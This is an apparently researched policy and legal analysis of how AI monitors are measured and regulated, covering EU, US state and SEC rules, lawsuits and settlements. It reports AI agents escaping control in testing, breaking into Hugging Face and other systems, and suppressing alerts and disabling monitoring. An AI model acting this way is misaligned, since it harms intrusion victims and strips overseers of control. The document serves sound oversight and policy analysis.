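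Because of this selection effect, the number of published incidents is a poor measure of how good a company's monitor is. Suppose agents at one company make 1,000 attempts to break into other systems, and its monitor misses 10% of them. Agents at another company make 200 attempts, and its monitor misses 50%. In both cases 100 attempts get through. If victims notice the same share of them, the two monitors will appear equally good, although the second company's monitor misses attempts at five times the rate.

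Failures that nobody notices don't get recorded, which makes monitors look better than they are. The Medicare intrusion would probably have gone unnoticed if OpenAI hadn't searched its old records. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents and is using AI to search 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to The Indian Express. A company that never ran such a search would have a cleaner record but might be less safe.

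Outside reviewers can also worry that their reports will discourage disclosure. Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might make AI companies less willing to invite outsiders in after a serious incident. They acknowledge that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A reviewer with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

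A bank comparing two providers should therefore ask each one how many attempts its monitors stopped and how many got through. It should also ask how each provider searched for attempts its monitors missed, and what share of planted attempts the monitors caught.

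## What the law requires, and the maximum fines

A provider can decline to answer such questions unless a contract or law requires it to. None of the main AI laws in the EU, California, Illinois and New York requires a company to publish its monitor's miss rate. They mostly cover who must watch a system or check the company's controls, and how quickly the company must report an incident.

The EU's AI Act requires monitoring throughout a system's life but leaves it to the companies that sell and use the system. Illinois requires a yearly check by an independent outsider. An older US rule on stock trading comes closest to requiring a monitor that works continuously and is separate from the party it watches.

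The EU's strictest monitoring rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a school place or an essential service. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which companies can adapt to many products. The state laws cover frontier models, which took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Most of the duties in these state laws fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

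| Law | Monitoring duty | Who carries it out | Must they be independent? | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems | Yes, throughout the system's life | The provider | No | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems | Yes, during use | The deployer's own staff | No | Same dates | Same |
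| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Track and report serious incidents | The provider | No, but the European Commission can evaluate the model | Duties August 2025, enforcement 2 August 2026 | Same |
| California SB 53 | Not expressly; safety framework and incident reports | The developer | No | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Not expressly; safety plan and incident reports | The developer | No | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
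| Illinois SB 315 | Not expressly; framework, incident reports and annual audit | The developer; a third party for the audit | Yes, for the audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813 | None; voluntary verification | Verifiers that the state designates | Yes | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | None |
| California AB 1405 | None; registration of auditors | Registered auditors | Yes | 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
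| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Yes, before and after each trade | The broker | From its customers only | Adopted in 2010 | No cap in the rule itself |

### EU duties for high-risk systems

If an EU bank buys an AI system to score loan applicants' creditworthiness, the Act treats that system as high-risk. The onboarding agent in the earlier examples would probably fall outside this category, because checking where a rich client's money came from isn't credit scoring. A bank could therefore give an agent a lot of freedom with sensitive files and still have none of the following duties.

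Article 12 covers capture, the first step in the monitoring chain. The scoring system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that the provider and the bank can trace problems later. Other articles require both to keep the logs they control for at least six months. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in records that were 54 days old, so six months is long enough to be useful. Article 12 doesn't require a second copy that the system can't reach, which would be the obvious protection against an agent that alters its own log.

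Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use, which includes noticing anomalies, overriding a score and stopping the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a crowd, two people must normally confirm it separately. Both can work for the organisation that runs the system.

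Under Article 26, the bank must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, tell the provider what it finds, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank already subject to EU rules on internal governance meets the monitoring duty by following those rules, so the Act may do little to change how the bank monitors the system.

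Article 26 makes the deployer, here the bank, a monitor outside the provider. The bank has no reason to hide its supplier's mistakes, but it may be slow to question a system that lets it process loans cheaply. It also depends on the supplier's instructions to know what to look for.

The provider's own duty is post-market monitoring, the EU's term for collecting and analysing data on a system after it goes on sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 72* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, providers must do this "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime. The data can come from deployers or elsewhere, and must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could matter for groups of agents like those that attacked Hugging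 Face. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and the risk.

Article 72 does not require the provider to watch each action as it happens. A provider that collected error rates from its customers every month might comply, even though it could not stop a bad decision in time. The article also gives no role to an independent party. The details may become clearer when the Commission publishes its guidance, which is due by 2 September 2027 and will include a template for the monitoring plan. The earlier text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* page, required a binding template by 2 February 2026.

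Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must usually report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

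A reporting deadline only helps once somebody has noticed the problem. The Medicare intrusion would probably not have qualified under Article 73. If it had, a 15-day limit would have halved the time OpenAI took to report the intrusion after discovering it, but would not have shortened the longer delay before the discovery. A company with a poor monitor finds fewer incidents to report, so a reporting duty needs to come with a monitoring duty.

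The duties for high-risk systems were supposed to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed most of them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for stand-alone systems, such as the bank's credit scorer, is 2 December 2027. Systems inside products already covered by EU safety rules have until 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Articles 72 and 73 will probably wait for the same dates in practice because they apply only to high-risk systems, although the postponement formally concerns a different chapter. Systems already on the market by then have a grace period, which generally lasts until their design changes significantly.

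### How large an EU fine can be

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists the three levels of fine set by Article 99. A company that uses AI in a way the Act prohibits can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. Most other breaches by providers and deployers carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information carries up to €7.5 million or 1%. The limit is the higher of the two figures, or the lower for small and medium-sized companies.

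A bank that fails to monitor its credit-scoring system can be fined at the 3% level, because Article 99 lists deployers' duties under Article 26. Article 99 doesn't list Article 72, which requires providers to do post-market monitoring. But a provider that fails to do so can still be fined at the same level, because the Act makes this monitoring part of the quality management system that every provider of a high-risk system must have.

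For providers of general-purpose models, the formula is in the European Commission's *Article 101* page:

maximum fine = the higher of 3% × worldwide annual turnover and €15 million

For a provider with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €60 million. For one with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 15% of turnover. The maximum stays at €15 million for any turnover below €500 million, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. Article 101, unlike Article 99, has no exception for small firms. A start-up with a turnover of €40 million could therefore owe up to €15 million as the provider of a general-purpose model, compared with up to €1.2 million as the provider of a high-risk system.

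These amounts are maximums. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently and hear the provider's side. When setting the amount, it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

The European Commission has been able to impose these fines on providers of the most advanced models since 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. Providers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of these models. They must also assess and reduce its systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole, and track and report serious incidents.

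Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine a provider that refuses to give it access to a model for an evaluation. METR and Redwood, by contrast, needed an invitation from OpenAI and its agreement to the terms. The Commission is also independent of the provider in a way that no paid assessor can be. But it evaluates a model only when it sees a need, and nobody is required to use this power to monitor the model day to day.

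### Three state laws, one with an independent audit

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require a large developer to publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The bank has none of these duties if it only rents a model.

None of the three expressly requires a developer to run a monitor. They come closest in what they require the framework to cover. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires it to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and to address the risk that a model the company uses internally will get around its oversight. A developer could hardly do this convincingly without some kind of monitor, but it can choose which kind.

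In California, a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. New York first planned maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports.

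New York also dropped a requirement for an independent audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists third-party audits among the provisions in earlier drafts that the final law omits. Capitol News Illinois has reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough. This seems to be a mistake or to describe a draft, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also finds no audit requirement in New York or California.

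Of the three, only Illinois requires an independent check. Each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

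The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the power to carry them out. Carlucci and colleagues could not determine from the companies' public documents who may pause or restrict a model, so the report could provide information that outsiders now lack. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain what kind of material it redacted and why.

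The auditor checks whether the developer has done what the act and its own framework require. An auditor can test a developer's promise that a monitor covers all internal coding, but there is little to test if the developer promises only "appropriate oversight". The penalty for breaking a framework also gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which may limit this. A monitor could also fail for months between audits without the auditor knowing.

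The Illinois incident rules have a similar gap. A developer must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk, which in Illinois means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The Medicare intrusion would almost certainly not have qualified. When an incident does qualify, the developer reports it to the state, not to the organisation whose systems the agent entered.

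The American penalties are much smaller than the European ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, while the EU's limit at a turnover of €500 million is 3%. For a company with revenue of 20 billion in either currency, the maximum fine is €600 million in the EU and $3 million in Illinois for a repeated violation. Fines for several violations could add up, but it would take 200 at the higher Illinois rate to reach a comparable sum.

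### California's market for auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws about the people who might do such checks. SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in the risks of AI systems. In setting the criteria, the agency must consider whether a verifier is free of control by the company it assesses. The verifier can charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on its findings.

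The act explicitly lets developers and deployers operate without an audit. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant evidence, which might be reason enough for a bank to pay for one.

AB 1405 regulates auditors who check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, they must register before they offer or conduct such audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't take on a company if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. An auditor also can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these rules under certain conditions.

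Of the two states, only Illinois requires an audit, but its rule on conflicts of interest is looser than California's. California's rule covers business relationships, while the Illinois act mentions only a "financial interest" and doesn't define the phrase. Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, would have a hard time passing California's test. Whether it would fail the Illinois test depends on how a court reads "financial interest".

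### Whether federal law overrides the states

No federal statute appears to have displaced these laws. According to the National Law Review, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation in December 2025. Such an order directs federal agencies but can't repeal a state statute, and only Congress or the courts could set these laws aside. At the end of August 2026, SB 813's sponsor, state senator Jerry McNerney, was still arguing that California had to act because the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). The White House Accord that followed in September is voluntary, so it doesn't change these laws.

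Congress could still intervene before the first Illinois audits in 2028. A developer can comply with the Illinois act by following a federal law or guidance document that the state has approved, but only if that law or document requires incident reports and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

### The market access rule for brokers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dealt with a related problem in 2010. Some brokers let customers with fast trading programs send orders to an exchange under the brokers' names without the orders passing through the brokers' own checks. A faulty program could place thousands of bad orders before anyone noticed. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, ended this practice.

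A broker with access to a market must now have automatic controls that stop orders from reaching the exchange if they would exceed a set credit or capital limit, or if their price or size suggests a mistake. Surveillance staff must also receive reports immediately after trades. In AI terms, the rule requires both a blocking monitor and an after-the-fact monitor. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

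The rule also requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker can buy the software from another company, but that company has to be independent of the customer whose orders the software checks. A trading firm can't supply or adjust the limits on its own trading, with narrow exceptions for customers that are themselves registered brokers.

This separation is only partial. A broker earns money from its customers' trades, so it has some reason to set loose limits on them. When the broker trades with its own money, the same company runs both the trading program and the controls. The Hugging Face breach resembled the second case, because OpenAI ran the agents, the test environment and the monitors. An equivalent rule for AI would have required OpenAI to have automatic limits and an executive to certify them, but it would not have required the involvement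 of anyone outside the company.

A bank that rents an agent gives it access to court records and client files, much as a broker gives a customer access to an exchange. Under an equivalent requirement, the bank itself would have to control the agent's limits rather than leave them to the agent's supplier. It could buy monitoring software, but only from a company independent of that supplier. Setting the limits would be harder than in trading because the bank would first need a written boundary for its agent.

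Even the market access rule does not require a continuous monitor that is independent of everyone who profits, and no AI law in the table goes as far as that rule. EU law requires some monitoring, though only on paper until the high-risk duties begin. The American states require it only indirectly, through frameworks that companies write for themselves.

### Reasons for and against outside checks

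The Act defines the purpose of post-market monitoring as learning from a system's use whether it needs immediate correction. EU lawmakers left this monitoring with the provider because usually only the provider can make the correction. That reasoning is persuasive for ordinary defects, such as a credit scorer that becomes less accurate, but less so when the data would embarrass the provider. The EU chose the delay because policymakers needed more time to prepare standards, tools and guidelines, according to Pinsent Masons.

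Daniel Didech, the Illinois act's House sponsor, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel. He said governments had responded to each with safeguards so that people could trust it. Like Yeomans's analogies, this is an argument for safeguards but doesn't establish who should run them. The law firm Cooley sees the Illinois audit as a possible next phase of AI regulation, in which outsiders verify what companies used to report about themselves. Cooley's view is closer to Sawaf's argument from legitimacy.

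The Business Software Alliance (2026), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argues in a letter against SB 813 that California is licensing verifiers before deciding which uses of AI need them or what they should examine. The bill required neither minimum experience nor independent proof that a verifier's methods work, yet a state designation would give the verifier credibility with customers and courts. The Alliance also fears that California's criteria will diverge from international standards, and that companies will feel forced to buy a "voluntary" audit as protection against lawsuits.

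The point about competence is strong. Nobody has yet shown that an auditor can reliably tell a good AI monitor from a bad one, and a poor auditor with a state designation might reassure people more than it should. But auditors are unlikely to gain experience if every state waits for experienced auditors before asking for audits. The worry about lawsuits is also reasonable. The final act rules out liability based solely on failing to meet a standard, but it doesn't expressly prevent a claimant from pointing out that a company chose not to be audited.

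The Business Software Alliance's alternative would require companies with high-risk AI to assess its likely impact and run a risk management programme. The programme could include a good monitor, which the company itself would design, run and evaluate.

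## Penalties and lawsuits over missing controls

A company can face penalties for poor monitoring under laws that don't mention AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two such laws on 16 November 2026, and other states have used consumer-protection law against chatbot makers. These suits rest on allegations. Companies that have paid over missing controls have done so mostly in settlements with regulators, and the largest sums were in finance.

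### California's case against OpenAI

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them with too little oversight, in an environment whose flaws the models could exploit. It says OpenAI removed safeguards for these tests while assuring the public that it ran them under strict control and constant monitoring. The office also alleges that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies by continuing to test. The state makes these claims "on information and belief", which means it believes them but has not yet proved them.

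OpenAI's technical report confirms that staff saw warnings and let the tests continue. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of the breach only when Hugging Face informed it. But according to OpenAI's report, staff made the connection themselves while investigating an alert from a security tool, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public. A court may have to settle this, because it bears on how badly OpenAI's monitoring failed.

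The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state alleges OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. A company that advertises constant oversight and doesn't provide it is therefore more exposed to such a claim than one that promised nothing, which gives companies an incentive to promise less. The Illinois penalty for breaking a published framework creates the same incentive.

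The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised. The state argues that the harm unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society. Much of that harm hasn't happened, so the state will have to persuade the court that the risk is serious enough.

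California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it return money or property gained through unfair competition and surrender profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose civil penalties. International Business Times UK reported that no court had ruled on either claim.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the leading AI companies have recognised, CBS News reports. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

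He is right that the problem is common. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models. It also reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain those models through prompts. But the reply doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its oversight, because other companies' break-ins don't affect whether OpenAI's statements were true.

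The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena in September. The state says it received public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively and will continue to. Fifteen states, including Pennsylvania, have also demanded answers from the company about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

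### How the court counts violations

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation oversees. The total they could owe depends on what the court counts as one violation.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If the court counted 80 violations, the maximum penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. It could instead count the roughly 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack, or the people who received a misleading statement about safety. The table's figure of one million people is hypothetical, and none of these calculations predicts the actual penalty.

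| One violation is | Number | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| An agent in the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| A person who received a misleading statement | 1 million (invented) | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

California courts have previously calculated penalties by counting statements. In the state's case against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge found about 275,000 violations and set the penalty at $1,250 for each, or about $344 million. An appeals court reduced the total to about $302 million in 2022. The state had to prove at trial what the company's marketing said and how widely it had circulated. It would have to prove the same things about OpenAI's statements on monitoring, most of which appeared in technical documents that few customers read.

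If the court counts only incidents or agents, the penalty will be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, and the other remedies will matter more. The profits OpenAI would have to surrender could be large, but they are hard to calculate. The unreleased research model in the breach, for example, had no sales. The state could argue that OpenAI saved money or released products sooner by testing unsafely, but it would need evidence of how much money or time OpenAI saved.

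A court order could directly affect OpenAI's work, but one that only required the company to monitor its tests might change little, because OpenAI says it now monitors every evaluation and reinforcement-learning run of its most capable models. A more useful order would specify who can stop a test, how soon someone must respond to an alert, and who outside OpenAI checks compliance. Regulators have ordered similar outside checks in other industries.

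### Consumer-protection suits over chatbots

Eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 14 October 2026. Each alleges that OpenAI marketed the chatbot as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at serious risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

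*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states behind the eight suits share the same lawyers and that the complaints contain large identical passages. The suits therefore may not reflect eight separate investigations, and a mistake in one complaint is likely to appear in the others. The number of suits still raises OpenAI's legal risk, because it has to defend itself in eight courts and a loss in one could encourage other states to sue.

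Oregon and Virginia sued Elon Musk's companies on 23 November over sexualised images of adults and children made with the chatbot Grok. Virginia alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" that most major developers use, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). X, through its Safety account, called such material abhorrent, blamed users who had broken the terms of service, and said the company had tightened Grok's protections this year.

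The missing control here is close to a blocking monitor, because a filter can check each image before the user receives it. Comparison with other developers helps Virginia, though it can't help California in the same way. If most of Grok's rivals blocked these images, the control was available and affordable. Musk's companies could hardly claim ignorance after January, when 35 attorneys general asked them to stop Grok from producing child sexual abuse material. Oregon's attorney general goes further and argues that the companies kept their changes ineffective so as not to discourage use. The public evidence doesn't settle this, but internal documents could support or refute it.

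### Penalties regulators have imposed

The first three cases in the table involved AI or other algorithms that made or guided decisions. The Knight Capital and JPMorgan cases, which did not involve AI, are included for comparison. All five companies settled or consented to an order, so no court tested the regulators' accounts at trial.

| Company, regulator and year | Missing control | Payment | Monitoring ordered? | Outside party ordered? |
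|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid, Federal Trade Commission (FTC), 2023 | Checks on false matches by face recognition | No fine; five-year ban on the technology | Yes, for any later system | Only to assess data security |
| Two Sigma, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 2025 | Limits on who could change trading models | $90 million | Not among the main terms | Not among the main terms |
| Earnest, Massachusetts attorney general, 2025 | Tests of a lending model for discrimination | $2.5 million | Yes, by the company, with reports to the state | No |
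| Knight Capital, SEC, 2013 | Automatic limits on faulty orders | $12 million | Existing rule already required it | Yes, a consultant |
| JPMorgan, three US regulators, 2024 | Surveillance of trading on at least 30 venues | About $450 million | Yes | Yes, to assess the surveillance |

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops to identify people it suspected of theft or other trouble. When the system reported a match, staff might follow the customer, search them or call the police. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not regularly test the system's accuracy once it was in use or track how often it was wrong. In one five-day period the system raised more than 900 alerts for a single image, in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. A simple rule could have caught this, since nobody visits that many shops across a continent in five days. The FTC's order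 banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years and required it to monitor any similar system it used afterwards.

A ban can hurt a company more than a fine if the company depends on the system. Rite Aid could still sell medicine without face recognition, but a bank that had dismissed half its onboarding staff after introducing an agent would struggle if a regulator banned the agent.

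Two Sigma is an investment firm whose computer models decide what to buy and sell. Its staff had recognised by March 2019 that too many people could alter the models' settings, but the SEC found that the firm did not fix this until August 2023. In the meantime, an employee changed more than a dozen models without permission. Some clients gained, while others lost about $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. The $90 million penalty covered both the missing control and agreements that could have discouraged departing employees from reporting misconduct.

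A log of each change, checked by someone outside the modelling team, would probably have exposed the employee's changes sooner. The SEC's findings depend heavily on how long Two Sigma had known about the weakness, which would have been easier to excuse if the firm had found and fixed it within a month.

Earnest, a student-loan company, settled with Massachusetts for $2.5 million in July 2025. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its AI lending model for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The model's inputs included the average loan default rate among former students of the applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models, keep written controls and report on its compliance to the state. Earnest runs the tests itself, without an independent monitor.

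The case resembles what NIST calls monitoring for large-scale impacts. No single rejected applicant could have shown that the model was unfair, because the pattern appears only across thousands of decisions. Someone approving loans one at a time would probably have missed it too.

Knight Capital, a stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to copy new software onto one of eight servers, and old code on that server sent millions of orders to the market. In its first case under the market access rule, the SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls to stop such orders. Knight paid $12 million and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so avoiding the loss was a stronger reason than avoiding a fine to have a monitor that could block orders.

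Before the market opened that day, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them when they arrived. As with OpenAI's early warnings, more alerts alone would not have helped.

JPMorgan's case is the closest to a penalty for missing monitoring alone. The bank had to watch its trading for signs of market abuse, but data from at least 30 trading venues did not fully reach its surveillance system, and it failed to check billions of orders or trades. JPMorgan said it had found no employee misconduct and no harm to clients or the market as a result. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (which supervises national banks) and the Federal Reserve fined it about $348 million in total. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission added $200 million but credited half of that against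 the other fines.

JPMorgan could have found the gap by comparing the number of orders at each venue with the number that reached the monitor. For some venues, it had assumed that data straight from an exchange would be complete. Similarly, about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed. Finding either gap requires two counts from separate sources and someone assigned to compare them, but no sophisticated scorer.

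JPMorgan paid far more than Earnest mainly because it was much bigger and had a specific duty to monitor its trading. No AI law in California, New York or Illinois explicitly imposes a similar duty, so these amounts can't be used to predict what an AI company would pay. The EU's monitoring duties for high-risk systems will be a closer match to JPMorgan's duty once they take effect.

The outside parties in these orders, Knight's consultant and JPMorgan's assessors, reviewed and reported on the companies' controls but did not run the monitors. Their role was closer to the Illinois auditor's than to a monitor's. Regulators seem willing to require an independent check after a failure, but they left daily monitoring to the companies themselves.

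### When customers sue

Customers and victims can also sue without waiting for a regulator. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled against the airline over its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt had asked about discounted fares after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Another page of the airline's site contradicted this, and Air Canada refused to pay.

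Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving wrong information to someone entitled to rely on it. It found that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another, and awarded damages of C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

Unlike the settlements above, this was a decision on the merits. It doesn't bind other courts, and another tribunal might take a different view of another company's warnings to customers. But a bank that tells a client its AI agent was to blame should expect the same result.

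A monitor could have caught the error by comparing the chatbot's answers with the airline's published policy. Monitoring wouldn't have been worth the cost for a single customer, but if 10,000 customers had received the same wrong answer and each lost the same amount, the damages would have been about C$6.5 million. Catching the mistake on the first day would have prevented nearly all of that. Early detection therefore matters more for a widely used system than for a single employee who gives bad advice.

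### When the monitor had raised an alarm

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has said its systems flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Staff banned the account and considered telling the police, but didn't because they judged that there was no credible or imminent plan. Families of victims have sued OpenAI, arguing that it knew of the danger and should have warned someone. A court has to decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn and whether a warning would have prevented the attack.

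Most of the monitoring chain worked here. The scorer raised an alarm, the alarm passed sorting, and people reviewed it. The dispute is about the intervention. Banning the account stopped the shooter from using it but did not alert the police in Tumbler Ridge.

OpenAI also had reasons to set a high threshold for reporting users to the police. Many people write violent things to a chatbot and never hurt anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company flags 50,000 such accounts a year and that five of the users later attack someone. Reporting every account would give the police 10,000 reports for each attacker and expose tens of thousands of harmless people to investigation. Any useful threshold will miss some cases. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI set its threshold carelessly or misapplied it to this account.

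Victims' families and survivors of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing to hold OpenAI's chatbot liable for the attack. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss their amended claims as not valid under established law. If the court agrees, it may never have to decide how well OpenAI monitored the gunman's conversations.

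### Carelessness before and after an alarm

American judges sometimes describe negligence with a formula from the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the expected loss it would prevent, or

B < P × L

where P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. Courts rarely put numbers in, but the formula explains why an alarm changes a company's legal position.

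In the earlier example, agents took 10 million actions a day, of which 100 were harmful. Suppose that a harmful action costs $1,000 and a five-minute review costs $5. The expected loss from a randomly chosen action is one cent, so a company can reasonably leave it unreviewed. If the scorer and filter flag an action, it has about a 15% chance of being harmful, and the expected loss rises to about $150, or 30 times the cost of a review. A company that leaves flagged actions unreviewed is therefore careless by this test.

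A company can be found negligent even if its competitors were just as careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tug company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting new devices. OpenAI's remark that every major AI lab faces the same challenge would therefore be an incomplete defence to a negligence claim. OpenAI would have a stronger defence if it could show that no available monitor would have caught the problem.

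### Monitoring records as evidence

A monitor can reduce a company's liability by stopping the harm, which usually leaves nothing to sue over. If the harm happens anyway, the monitor's records can show that the company looked for problems, measured its miss rate and responded quickly to alerts. A company that can show it caught 180 of the 200 harmful actions it planted as tests last month is in a much better position than one that can only say it took safety seriously.

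The same records can be used to prove that the company knew of the risks. California's suit against OpenAI relies heavily on what the company itself found and disclosed, including its count of over 80 lost-control cases. The state also cites OpenAI's October report that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. The state uses the warnings that OpenAI staff saw before the Hugging Face breach as part of its argument that the attack was foreseeable.

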